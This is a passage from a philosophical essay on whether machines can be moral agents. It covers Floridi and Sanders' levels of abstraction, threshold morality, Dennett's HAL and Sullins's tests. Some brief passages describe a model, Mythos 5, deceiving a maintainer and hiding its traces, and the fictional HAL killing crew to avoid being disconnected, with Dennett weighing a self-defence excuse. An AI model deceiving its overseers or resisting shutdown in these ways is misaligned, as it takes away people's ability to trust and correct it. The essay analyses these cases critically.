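- *A single game.* The observer sees the board after each move and the final result. Floridi and Sanders classify Menace as interactive and autonomous at this level but not as adaptable, because one game cannot show whether its way of choosing moves is changing.
- *A series of games.* The observer now has a long list of results. If Menace loses half of its first hundred games and none of its last hundred, ordinary statistics will show that its way of playing has changed. It meets all three criteria and is an agent.
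- *The whole system.* The observer also sees the beads and the operator's instructions. Menace is no longer adaptable, and so it is not an agent.

The last result holds even though Menace is still learning, because what counts as the rule depends on what the observer can see. For someone who sees only the games, the rule is the probability of each move in each position, which changes as Menace learns. For someone who also sees the beads, the rule is that the probability of a move equals the number of its beads divided by the total in the box. This rule stays the same in every game. Only the number of beads changes, and at this level the beads are part of the state.

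The claim that Menace is autonomous is less convincing. Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as changing state without a stimulus. Menace makes the opening move unprompted, but every later move is a response to its opponent, even if its choices look random to the spectator, as Floridi and Sanders point out. By a strict reading of their definition, Menace has very little autonomy.

### An AI agent with a memory

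The same analysis applies to many current AI agents. Such an agent typically consists of a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and a program that lets the model use other software. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same while the agent is in use. Many agents can also save notes and read them later.

Suppose a small firm uses a software agent to book business trips. When a sales manager complains about a 6 a.m. flight it booked, the agent saves a note and from then on avoids early departures, first for her and eventually for her colleagues. It also checks fares overnight and rebooks when they fall, so it is more plausibly autonomous than Menace.

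Someone who watches the system make one booking has no evidence of adaptability. The firm's office manager, who sees a year of bookings but never opens the notes, sees the way it chooses flights change, so at her level it is an agent. An engineer who can inspect both the notes and the weights sees that it applies the same weights to whatever the notes and the latest request contain. The notes correspond to Menace's beads, and the weights to the operator's instructions. At the engineer's level, only the system's state has changed, so it is not an agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Without its notes, it would not be an agent at the office manager's level either, because it would keep booking the six o'clock flight.

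Retraining the model would change its weights, but an observer could still include the weights in the state and treat the training procedure as the fixed rule.

Anyone who opens Menace's matchboxes can see at once why it prefers the centre square, but an engineer can have a complete list of the agent's weights and still be unable to explain why it chose a particular hotel. Floridi and Sanders's criterion does not account for this difference, because it depends on which features are among the observables, not on whether anyone understands them. In practice, the engineer may have to study the agent from the outside, much as the office manager does.

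### Does agency depend on who is looking?

The main objection to the definition is that whether something is an agent seems to depend on what the observer happens to see. When a spectator opens one of Menace's boxes, Menace itself does not change, yet it stops being an agent at the level the spectator can now adopt.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 was interactive and autonomous, judging by what the maintainer could see, and it seemed to adapt. Anthropic could add the weights and the full record of the run to the observables, and would then find a fixed rule instead of adaptation. Anthropic would therefore have the best grounds for denying that the model was an agent, even though it has the most power to correct it. A manufacturer could even turn a product into an agent by keeping its code secret, and reverse this by publishing it.

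Part of this objection confuses a level of abstraction with what a person knows. Michie knew exactly how the matchboxes worked, but he could still decide to record only the results of the games. Menace is adaptable relative to the results alone, but not relative to the results and the beads together, and anyone can check both statements. Similarly, a passenger in a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and in motion relative to the track, regardless of what she knows about it.

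Floridi and Sanders invite the confusion, however. They argue that the level without the code is the appropriate one for modern software because users usually cannot read the code. This does make agency depend on what people are allowed to see. A machine could then be classified as an agent because its code is a trade secret, which seems a poor reason.

The computer scientists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf develop a version of the objection in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They distinguish the user's view of a machine from the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the machine does. If the machine cannot modify the table, a designer can tell it apart from a human being, even if a user cannot. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They then consider a machine with a fully modifiable table. This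 machine can learn and have intentions in a technical sense, and it meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even in this case.

The conclusions about designers are plausible, since what designers could see and control clearly affects what they are responsible for. It is less clear why the designer's view should also decide whether the machine is an agent. An office manager deciding whether to keep using the travel software does not need the table. Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, explains that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf themselves later added a third level, that of society, because these machines affect people who neither design nor use them.

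Richard Lucas raised a more fundamental objection in the same volume. Floridi and Sanders sometimes call a level "natural", as if the object's nature made that level preferable. Lucas denies that there are any natural levels. He also finds difficulties in all three criteria and concludes that the account is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. Floridi replied that Lucas's chapter rested on serious misunderstandings and could not be fixed. Demir, who edited the book, still considered it valuable because it gives readers a reason to re-examine Floridi's arguments.

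Floridi and Sanders had already given a more substantial reply in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), where they denied that "anything goes" as long as people say which level they are using. They argued that levels can be compared by how well they fit together, how fully they use the available data and how well they explain and predict. A suitable level also depends on the purpose. Someone tasting a wine considers its bouquet and acidity, someone ordering it needs the price and the supplier, and someone storing it needs to know when it will be ready to drink. Floridi gives practical aims even more weight in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (2010). People want models that describe and predict, but they also want to use, build and modify things successfully.

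This answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it does not obviously favour the level that Floridi and Sanders need. A spectator who has watched a thousand games can estimate how likely Menace is to open in the centre, but someone who counts the beads knows the exact probability. If prediction and full use of the data are the standard, the better level is the bead counter's, at which Menace is not an agent.

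Floridi and Sanders have a stronger case when they appeal to purpose. Menace's next opponent needs to know how well it plays now, and a tournament organiser may want to exclude it because it never loses. Both can learn what they need from the series of games, but someone who has to repair Menace needs to see the beads. The observables do not show whose purpose should count when the question is a moral one. The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen raises a related difficulty in *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014), where he asks how levels should be specified. He suggests that levels may need annotations, separate from their formal descriptions, to state the intended perspective.

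Besides convenience, Floridi and Sanders require that human beings qualify at the chosen level of abstraction, since they are the standard example of moral agents. This gives Floridi and Sanders a good answer to anyone who insists on the most detailed description available. If a scientist could record every cell in a child's brain, learning to read would presumably look like a change of state under fixed laws of nature, as Menace's learning does to someone who sees the beads. An observer who refuses to call Menace an agent for that reason would have to refuse the child as well.

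But the requirement leaves many levels to choose from. Human beings qualify as agents if the observables are only those of the three criteria, and so does Menace, if one is generous about its autonomy. A level that also included whether the thing understands what it is doing would still admit human beings but would exclude Menace. To justify the level that admits both, Floridi and Sanders have to show that it is better for moral purposes.

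## Floridi and Sanders on accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders define an action as *morally qualifiable* if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. This definition doesn't require motives or understanding, and it leaves open whether to judge an agent by its results, its intentions or its principles. An email filter counts as a moral agent because it can lose a message that matters to someone. An earthquake can kill people, but it is not a moral agent because it is not an agent in their sense.

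Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they present it as a way to discuss what machines do without first settling whether machines have feelings or mental states. Its main drawback, they say, is that it counts artificial agents as moral agents.

### The hospital test

To show that their level of abstraction suits moral purposes, Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both notice a patient, record data about her health, adjust the room temperature without being prompted, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. Each changed its behaviour several times in response to new information, and neither was simply following orders. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but Floridi and Sanders do not reveal which. They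 conclude that anyone who cannot tell from the footage should accept that both are moral agents. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) describes this as a "Turing-like test".

Failing to see a difference does not prove that there is none. A shopkeeper may be unable to tell a forged banknote from a real one at arm's length, but the forgery is still worthless. If H is human, a court would want to know whether the death was murder or a mistake, and the footage may not settle that. But whether H is a nurse or a machine, the hospital has to keep H away from other patients before that question is answered, and the footage is enough to justify doing so.

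The idea that people can judge an action before they know anything about the agent goes back to *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001). Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. Floridi and Sanders added *artificial evil*, the harm that autonomous software can do. They count an action as evil if it severely and unnecessarily damages the patient's welfare, or could do so. Judging whether an action is evil therefore doesn't require the facts about the agent that are needed to assign responsibility.

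But the same paper gives a reason to doubt that artificial evil is a separate kind. Floridi and Sanders observe that technology keeps turning natural evils into moral ones. Earlier generations could do little about famine and flood, but if anyone died of smallpox in future, people would be at fault because they know how to prevent it. By this reasoning, most harm done by a machine that people have built, can inspect and can switch off would be moral evil too, and artificial evil would cover only the harms that nobody could have prevented.

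### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi and Sanders consider four things that a critic might find missing from the footage, one of which is a goal. They reply that an observer could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and that both H and W would then show it. They leave it out because they want the same analysis to cover groups and institutions. This is a good answer as far as behaviour goes. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to get the data it had been asked for. A critic who says that this was not really the model's *own* goal has moved from behaviour to intentions.

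On that objection, a moral agent must want or mean to do what it does, and must be aware of doing it. Floridi and Sanders call intentional states "nice but unnecessary". Nobody has guaranteed access to the contents of another mind, so they prefer to rely on what an observer can record. Whether an agent means to play "the moral game", or knows that it is playing, matters only at a second stage, when people want to know whether it is responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could still regard human beings as sources of good and harm if they were zombies without feelings, knowledge or intentions. (Véliz (2021) also compares algorithms to zombies, but concludes that moral agency requires sentience.)

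The point about access to other minds is weak. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) object in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* that being hard to detect does not make something irrelevant. Nobody directly feels another person's pain, yet pain matters a great deal to moral judgement. Courts also infer intentions every day from what people did, said and knew. Floridi and Sanders's suggestion of two stages is stronger, because people often establish that someone has been harmed, and what caused it, before they ask about intentions.

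The third objection is that an artificial agent is not free. Floridi and Sanders answer that such agents are already free in the sense that they are not deterministic. They also think the agents pass the usual practical test for freedom. The agents would have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently because they take in information, govern themselves and adapt.

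This is their least convincing reply. Menace's operator draws beads at random, so Menace is not deterministic either, but that does not make it free. The practical test also relies on choosing, which sounds very much like one of the mental states they have just put aside. They could have said instead that freedom, like intention, matters only at the second stage.

### Whether all moral judgement is about blame

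Floridi and Sanders think that only the fourth objection, about responsibility, has real strength. They concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. The critic then argues that a moral agent must be something people could, in principle, put on trial, and that calling a machine a moral agent is meaningless if putting it on trial could never make sense.

Holding an agent responsible might be wrong for two reasons. It may be *unfair* because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, as when a nurse gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. Or it may make *no sense*, given the kind of thing the agent is. The critic claims that blaming a machine makes no sense, and Floridi and Sanders set fairness aside as irrelevant here.

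Floridi and Sanders answer by separating the task of identifying the source of a morally good or bad action from the task of evaluating whether that source deserves praise or blame. A critic who refuses to do the first without the second assumes that every judgement about what ought to happen is a judgement about responsibility. Floridi and Sanders call this "a juridical fallacy", because it treats ethics as if it were only a court. They add that someone who evaluates an agent is acting on it, so the agent becomes the patient of a second action. In their view, the critic has changed the subject from what the agent did to how people should treat it afterwards.

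They give three examples of moral agents that are not responsible:

- *Young children.* Good parents tell a small child that it was wrong to hit her brother, long before she is responsible for what she does.
- *Search-and-rescue dogs.* A dog that finds a missing walker is the source of something good. The walker may be very grateful, but the dog is playing a game and deserves no moral credit.
- *Oedipus.* In the Greek myth, Oedipus tries hard not to kill his father and does not mean to marry his mother, but does both. He is not responsible, yet he remains the source of the evil, and for Floridi and Sanders this combination is what makes the story tragic.

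The example of the child shows that moral judgement includes more than blame. But parents correct a child partly because she already understands a little and will understand more, so the correction prepares her for responsibility. Floridi and Sanders foresee this reply and offer the dog, which will never become responsible. However, the dog's trainer rewards it without explaining why it is good to save lives, and only the people discuss morality. To support their case for machines, Floridi and Sanders need an example of something that takes part in moral discussion but never becomes responsible, and they do not provide one.

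The case of Oedipus does not refute the view that only responsible beings are moral agents. He is an adult who can tell right from wrong, and he escapes blame because he did not know who his parents were. Blaming him would be *unfair*, but it would make sense, and Floridi and Sanders had set that kind of excuse aside. His case shows that a responsible being can do a terrible thing without being to blame for it, and a critic who holds that view can agree.

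### Morality as a threshold

If nobody is going to praise or blame the machine, people need another way to say whether it is good or bad. Floridi and Sanders use a *threshold function*, a rule that takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree on a tolerance beforehand. If *x* stands for the values of the observables at a given time, *f* for the threshold function and *T* for the tolerance, the agent is morally good as long as

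*f*(*x*) ≤ *T*

at all times. It is morally evil if some action takes it over the limit. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function could be the distance between their actual and their desired well-being.

Floridi and Sanders suggest judging a spam filter by the percentage of messages it handles wrongly, either by blocking a genuine message or by letting spam through. In 2001 they counted a filter as evil if it made any mistake, but they later considered a percentage more realistic for software that is still learning.

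Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages a month, and its users tolerate errors in 2% of them. In March it makes 12 errors, so the value of the function is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, and the filter is morally good. In April it makes 25 errors, so the value is 2.5% and the filter is morally evil. If the users had agreed on 3%, the filter would have been good in both months without behaving any differently, and if they had agreed on 1%, it would have been evil in both.

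People also choose what to measure. Suppose that in March the filter let nine advertisements through and blocked three genuine messages, one of them a job offer. In April, all 25 errors were advertisements it let through. The users might decide that a blocked message is ten times as bad as an advertisement. March's value would then be (9 + 3 × 10)/1,000, or 3.9%, while April's would stay at 2.5%, so March would now be the worse month.

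They also have to decide when to start measuring. If they keep a running percentage and the filter gets its first message wrong, its error rate is then 100%, and it has permanently failed.

Floridi and Sanders say that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgement. That alone does not make the result less moral, since people also set speed limits for one another. But a driver can understand why there is a limit outside a school, and can campaign against it or feel ashamed of breaking it. The filter can do none of these things, and its users settle everything among themselves.

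Floridi and Sanders's example of Menace shows how little "good" and "evil" may mean in their account. They imagine a computer game that uses a program like Menace as the player's opponent. They suggest that the program behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable number of practice games, because an easy opponent might ruin the game's sales. Most people would just call the program weak. A threshold function measures performance against a standard, and the result matters morally only if the standard protects something important, such as patients' health.

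Floridi and Sanders doubt that numbers alone can define moral thresholds for human beings and organisations. People expect honesty and equal opportunities from a company, but nobody has a formula for these. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi goes further and describes moral thresholds as matters for practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator". A formula can make an agreed standard more precise, but people still have to decide what the standard should be.

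### Censure for machines

When an agent exceeds the tolerance, Floridi and Sanders propose dealing with it directly instead of looking for its creator. They first ask whether a professional code could apply to it, using the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computing professionals, as their example. They find that nearly all of its 16 rules of ethical conduct would make sense in a machine's specification. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, which they are not sure one can reasonably expect of human engineers either.

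They then propose three grades of censure, each modelled on something that societies do to people:

1. *Monitoring and modification*, which corresponds to mild social disapproval. Engineers usually call it maintenance.
2. *Isolation*, in which someone moves the agent to a disconnected part of the digital world.
3. *Deletion without backup*, which corresponds to capital punishment.

Floridi and Sanders point out that antivirus software already works in much the same way. When it detects an infected file, it usually offers to notify the user or to repair, quarantine or delete the file. They also suggest that it may be time for agencies to police artificial agents, much as societies set up police forces and courts when human dealings became more complex and less direct. Such an agency would be useful if a trading program kept doing damage years after its owner's death.

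The antivirus comparison shows that the three grades can be applied in practice, but also that they do not depend on moral agency. Antivirus software can quarantine an infected photograph without anyone thinking the photograph has done wrong.

Floridi and Sanders argue that their approach has several benefits. People would no longer feel forced to assign responsibility no matter what, and could stop searching for a guilty individual when modern software is too complicated for the search to succeed. Developers would be free of a view that limits what they can build. People could also set standards of conduct for agents that are not responsible, because such standards would no longer presuppose responsibility.

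The last of these is the most valuable. It is useful to be able to say that a diagnostic program performs unacceptably badly without first finding a negligent programmer. But people can already do this without treating machines as moral agents. Manufacturers recall cars, and regulators ground aircraft, before anyone has established who is to blame.

Giving up the search for a responsible person can also leave victims without an explanation or compensation they may need, since the accountable machine can provide neither unless someone has arranged for it. Floridi insists, however, that calling a machine a moral agent "does not relieve the creator of that agent of responsibility". This makes the proposal safer, but it also means the search for responsible people often has to continue.

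### Whether "accountable" means more than "caused it"

For Floridi and Sanders, to be accountable for a good or bad action is to be its source, which requires a little more than causing it. Frost that bursts a pipe is not accountable for the damage, because it does not meet their three criteria for an agent.

The moral importance of these extra conditions is harder to see. Suppose two hospitals each lose a patient because the heating went off during a freezing night. One hospital's heating controller followed a fixed timetable, while the other's had learned to save fuel at night. Under these conditions, only the second controller is accountable, but both hospitals would disconnect the controller and call in an engineer. The second controller would need a different repair, because the engineer would have to correct what it had learned and check that it did not learn the same thing again, but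 that is hardly a reason to give it a different moral status.

A person can have a status between causing a harm and deserving blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him, but they would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. He may want to apologise to the parents or do something for them, and it matters to him and to them that he was the one driving. The same is true of Oedipus, who blinds himself when he learns what he has done. Accountability in this sense would be much more than causation, but it depends on feelings and on an understanding of what one has done, both of which mind-less morality leaves out.

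The word "accountable" is also a problem, because philosophers ordinarily use it to mean much the same as "morally responsible". Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, for example, treats the two as equivalent for anything subject to moral standards. Floridi and Sanders are free to give the word a new meaning, but readers may still assume the old one and believe that someone has been held to account.

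Floridi does not always keep to the new meaning. He normally holds that nobody can be responsible for something without also being accountable for it. In *The Ethics of Information*, however, he writes that parents may be responsible for how their adult children behave but are "certainly not accountable", since they will not go to prison if their son turns out to be a serial killer. He says the same may be true of engineers and their machines. Here "accountable" seems to mean liable to punishment, which cannot be what it means when applied to a spam filter.

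### Raising the river's banks

Calling a machine accountable might still be justified if it led people to respond to the machine in a specifically moral way. Floridi and Sanders have re-engineering in mind. They say that people may rightly alter an artificial agent so that it stops causing evil, and that this no more punishes the agent than building higher banks punishes a river.

The comparison defends them against the charge that they want to punish software, but it also weakens their case. A river is not a moral agent, so if re-engineering a machine is like raising a river's banks, it is something people do to things that are not moral agents. A council may have excellent moral reasons to raise the banks, since people downstream might otherwise drown, and it would be seriously at fault if it did nothing. But those reasons concern the council and the people downstream, and they don't give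 the river moral standing. Equally good reasons for repairing a machine wouldn't give the machine moral standing either.

Floridi's example of armed robots has the same difficulty. In 2007 the US army sent robots with machine guns to Iraq. Floridi argues that people should seriously consider whether such robots could be accountable, though not responsible, for foreseeable disasters. He recommends examining their design, setting clear criteria for them, checking their safety measures and, if necessary, controlling them differently or dismantling them. This is sensible advice, but all of it is addressed to human beings, and some human being could have foreseen any disaster that was foreseeable.

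Doing the same to a person would be very different. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that computers are easier to correct than people, and imagines someone cheerfully reporting that he has operated on a woman's brain, rewired the faulty part and found that she is now behaving well. The story is disturbing because the surgeon changes what she does without giving her a reason or asking what she thinks. Floridi and Sanders accept that re-engineering could be a nasty way to punish people. Nobody feels this way about a software update, which suggests people do not see the update as a response to a wrongdoer.

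Floridi and Sanders could reply that a response need not be addressed to anyone to be moral, and that preventing harm is enough. That is a reasonable view of prevention, but the response is then moral because of the people it protects, and calling the machine accountable adds nothing to it.

### A moral role without moral agency

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri suggest keeping the practical insight without calling artificial agents moral agents. They accept that artificial agents have a *moral role*, as when an algorithm improves lending by removing racial or religious discrimination. But they argue that having a moral role does not make something a moral agent. Brey similarly calls the morally significant parts of a network "moral factors".

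Their main reason is the philosophical distinction between action and mere behaviour. A system that helps to choose job applicants or diagnose patients may produce important results, but in their view it only processes information and reacts, without the beliefs or intentions that would make this an action. The three criteria therefore describe how a system functions, and a concept of moral agency that required nothing more would include too much to explain anything.

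Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object to making moral agency depend on the level of abstraction. They build on Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who argue that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards, so nobody may choose another. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi wrongly moves from claiming that something is a moral agent *at one level* to claiming that it *really is* one. They say that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind.

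Floridi would deny making that shift, because he holds that something is an agent only at some level of abstraction. He also never claims that the car has a mind. But his view then implies that a machine is accountable at a user's level of abstraction and not at an engineer's, and an inquiry into a hospital death would hear from both users and engineers.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also consider that a defender of Floridi might object that they are clinging to the human-centred tradition his theory is meant to question. They answer that the link between action and mental states comes from analysing what an action is, not from prejudice in favour of humans. If so, the link cannot rule out machines simply because they are machines, and a machine with its own beliefs and intentions would pass this part of their test. They say that current systems merely follow predetermined algorithms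 and do not understand justice or harm, but they offer little argument for this. "Predetermined" is also a poor description of a system that has learned most of what it does.

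## Dennett, Sullins and List on machines that could be fully responsible

Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent. Other philosophers think blame could be appropriate if the machine were capable enough. They set out the conditions something must meet before people can fairly hold it responsible, and then ask whether a machine could meet them.

### Dennett on the guilty mind

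Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in 1997 and republished by the MIT Press in 2020, is about HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After HAL appears to make a mistake, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, and Bowman then disconnects HAL.

In 1981 a faulty robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan pushed a repairman against another machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. Ordinary machines kill people too, but Dennett thinks this death made the news as far away as Philadelphia because people imagine that a robot might have a mind and so be capable of murder.

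English and American courts generally convict people of serious crimes only if they acted with a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Dennett quotes a definition that says a guilty mind can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. None of these requires emotion. A murderer who feels nothing is as guilty as a furious one, and Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty too. Dennett thinks many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs, at least in skeletal form.

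Dennett's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn away from the action. Its designers would not have dared to play the move. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov. People may congratulate the designers, just as they may congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents, but Kasparov himself went on to win the match.

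A sceptic could answer that Deep Blue's designers had put a great deal of human chess knowledge into it. That does not apply to AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, report that its developers believed it played better as they removed human input. It is hard to explain its victories by anyone's understanding of chess but its own.

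Credit for winning a game still falls far short of moral praise. Dennett points out that nobody could blame Deep Blue for anything, because it could not consider cheating. He imagines a grandmaster who deliberately loses to save a life or keep a promise. People might blame one who refused, but Deep Blue had no information about lives or promises.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system because an opponent can predict its moves by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. To deal with the world outside chess, it would have to monitor its own thinking and notice when it had fallen into a bad habit. It would then be a higher-order intentional system, with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice only because its designers built in that rule, and it cannot discuss or criticise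 the way it plays.

HAL can do this. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, so it notices that the fault is new rather than merely reacting to it. It complains that it cannot put some strange stories out of its mind. It also assures Bowman that it is enthusiastic about the mission, and this assurance may be sincere or a desperate ploy. Dennett thinks that only something capable of insincerity could give such an assurance sincerely.

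Dennett calls higher-order intentionality "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility", but he does not say that it is enough. A responsible machine would also have to be open to reasons and have some understanding of human life. It would not need to understand very much, since people do not excuse men who are too obtuse to imagine how women see things.

The 1996 draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?* cites Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) for this condition, which defines a second-order intentional system as one to which people ascribe beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. The second-order ones may be about somebody else's, as when *S* believes that *T* wants *p*, or about the system's own, as when *S* believes that *S* wants *p*.

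Dennett's main test for beliefs and desires about other minds is deception. One of his correspondents, Peter Ashley, was sitting in the only chair his dog could sleep in. The dog whimpered without success, then went and scratched at the front door. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe, falsely, that she wanted to go out. But if she always scratched at the door to get it opened, a simpler explanation is that she had learned that scratching makes Ashley stand up, much as people learn that a coin makes a machine deliver chocolate. Dennett would have been more impressed if she had tried something new, such as running to the window and growling.

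Responsibility requires more than skill at deception. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett argues that people are responsible for an intentional action only if they were aware of what they were doing and can say why. They must be in a "privileged position" to answer questions about their reasons, because otherwise there would be no special point in asking them. If people can give and listen to reasons, others can also argue them out of a course of action. Dennett adds Harry Frankfurt's condition that a person must be able to want different desires. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes meets this condition, whether or not she quits.

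Even the full set of conditions in the 1976 paper, which includes rationality, language and a special kind of self-consciousness, is not sufficient. Dennett regards the conditions as ideals that nobody meets perfectly, and he thinks any threshold below perfection would be arbitrary. This makes it impossible to prove that a machine, or a human being, qualifies.

### The case for HAL's defence

Someone who is capable of responsibility may still have an excuse, and Dennett considers whether HAL has one.

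HAL might have been insane. It could have states very like emotions, in the form of variables that redirect its attention, change its priorities and then fade. If a blown fuse or the strain of the mission had disrupted these states, a court should treat HAL's responsibility as diminished, as it would a human's. Dennett leaves open whether these states would be real emotions.

HAL might also have been brainwashed, since its makers trained it for the mission. Dennett distinguishes education from brainwashing by whether the pupil can still think for himself afterwards, which means responding to new evidence and rational persuasion. The only sign that HAL could not do this is that it made a mistake, although its makers thought it incapable of error. Dennett thinks the mistake proves very little, because HAL's programming is heuristic. It takes short cuts instead of examining every possibility,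 and any system that does this will sometimes go wrong. He quotes Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

The last excuse, duress, differs from insanity and brainwashing because the person's reason has not failed. It is working properly and gives them an overwhelming motive to do harm. Dennett's clearest case is killing in self-defence. If he were HAL's lawyer, he would argue that Bowman's plan to disconnect HAL was an assault, though not attempted murder, because Bowman would remove its memory units without destroying them. HAL may not have known that it could be revived, perhaps through its trainers' fault, and so could have believed it was fighting for its existence. It might also have believed that the mission would fail without it and that the mission mattered more than anything else. Dennett gives no verdict, but says that in that case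 HAL faced the same dilemma as a human being in its place.

This defence is much stronger for the killing of Poole than for the other three killings. The hibernating crew threatened nobody, so killing them was not self-defence. Only the importance of the mission could justify it, and a jury would probably convict a human commander who killed three sleeping colleagues for that reason.

We can argue about HAL using the considerations that would matter in a human being's trial, and this counts in Dennett's favour. However, HAL is a fictional character, and its writers decided what it believed and feared. Dennett's essay describes what a responsible machine would be like but does not show that anyone can build one. He expected that the practical route would be years of learning in a humanlike body, and he thought the most promising candidate was Cog, a robot then under construction at MIT. Language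 models have since learned a great deal about human life from text, without a body.

### Sullins's three tests

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, asks for less than Dennett. He argues that a robot does not have to be a person to be a moral agent. It has to pass three tests at a reasonable level of abstraction:

- *Autonomy.* No other agent directly controls the robot. This excludes a surgical robot that a doctor operates from another room.
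- *Intention.* The robot's behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm.
- *Responsibility.* People can make sense of the behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to someone, for example by attributing to it the belief that it must care for its patients.

The intention and the belief need only be apparent. Sullins says that nobody can prove intention in a stronger sense, even in human beings. He borrows the idea of levels of abstraction from Floridi and Sanders. They attribute only accountability to machines, whereas he holds that a robot that passes all three tests has responsibilities and rights.

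Sullins's main example is a robot nurse. Suppose one is looking after a ward at night and finds a prescription for ten times the usual dose. It withholds the drug, wakes the doctor and keeps checking on the patient. Nobody is steering it, so it is autonomous. A medicine cabinet that stays locked when a dose exceeds some limit would also have withheld the drug, but the limit completely explains what the cabinet did. The ward staff might be able to predict the robot only by supposing that it means to protect the patient and believes she is in its care, in which case it would also pass the other two tests. Sullins said in 2006 that no such machine was available. He recommended treating less capable robots, such as those that police forces and armies might use, like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators.

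Sullins is not entirely consistent about what the nurse needs. He says its beliefs may be merely apparent, but also that its programming must be complex enough for it to understand its role in the health care system. This requirement adds nothing if "understand" only means behaving as if it understood. If the word means more than that, we can no longer apply the tests without asking what is going on inside the nurse.

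The responsibility test also has an odd consequence for machines that behave badly. If a robot neglected its patients from the first day, nobody would have a reason to attribute a sense of duty to it, so it would not be a moral agent, even though a callous human nurse certainly is one. Sullins could reply that we should look at a longer record. If a robot cares for its patients for a year and then hides a mistake, hiding it is some evidence that the robot had recognised its duty to them.

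In the July test, Mythos 5 acted without step-by-step direction, and its deception of the maintainer seemed deliberate, so it plausibly meets Sullins's first two criteria. Its attempt to cover its traces suggests that it expected people to object, but it could have expected this without recognising any duty to them. It also had no role that involved looking after the maintainer. The episode therefore does not make Mythos 5 a full moral agent by Sullins's standards.

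### Guide dogs

Sullins compares robots with guide dogs to show that a robot need not be either a tool or a person. If technology means adapting nature to human purposes, a guide dog is technology. Yet people praise the dog as well as its trainer, and Sullins suggests two reasons for doing so. Anything that performs its function well might share in the moral value of what it helps people do. More controversially, a dog has wants of its own and so perhaps some "meagre moral responsibilities". He thought that no robot of the time had a mind to match a guide dog's, but that some were already more like guide dogs than hammers.

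Audrey Balogh of McGill University rejects the comparison in *Probing Networked Agency* (2019). She accepts that a guide dog shares moral responsibility with its trainer but denies that a robot can, because a dog has a nature before anyone trains it, whereas people have made everything about a robot. As evidence, she mentions that dogs of the same breed behave alike even when they grow up in different homes.

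Balogh considers three objections. The first is that training and breeding a dog amount to programming it. She replies that trainers and breeders work on biological material they did not create and can only partly change. The second is that some robots learn too. She replies that people designed how these robots learn and so set the limits of what the robots can become. The third is that natural selection might count as the dog's designer, but nobody has shown that natural selection intends anything.

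The evidence about breeds does not support her very well, because people created the breeds, often by selecting for behaviour. It is also unclear why a nature that nobody designed should make anything responsible, since wasps have such a nature and are not responsible. Her final reply makes the designer's intention decisive, which turns the argument into one about freedom.

Both sides may also credit the dog with too much responsibility. Most people who praise a guide dog do not think it would deserve moral blame for leading its owner into the road. They would blame the trainer or conclude that the dog was unsuited to the work. The comparison makes it plausible that a machine could be more than a tool like a hammer, but it does not show that a machine could be fully responsible.

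### List on companies and machines

Companies provide a better precedent, because people blame them all the time. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The philosopher Philip Pettit had used the case to argue for corporate responsibility, and List agrees that treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this gap in responsibility.

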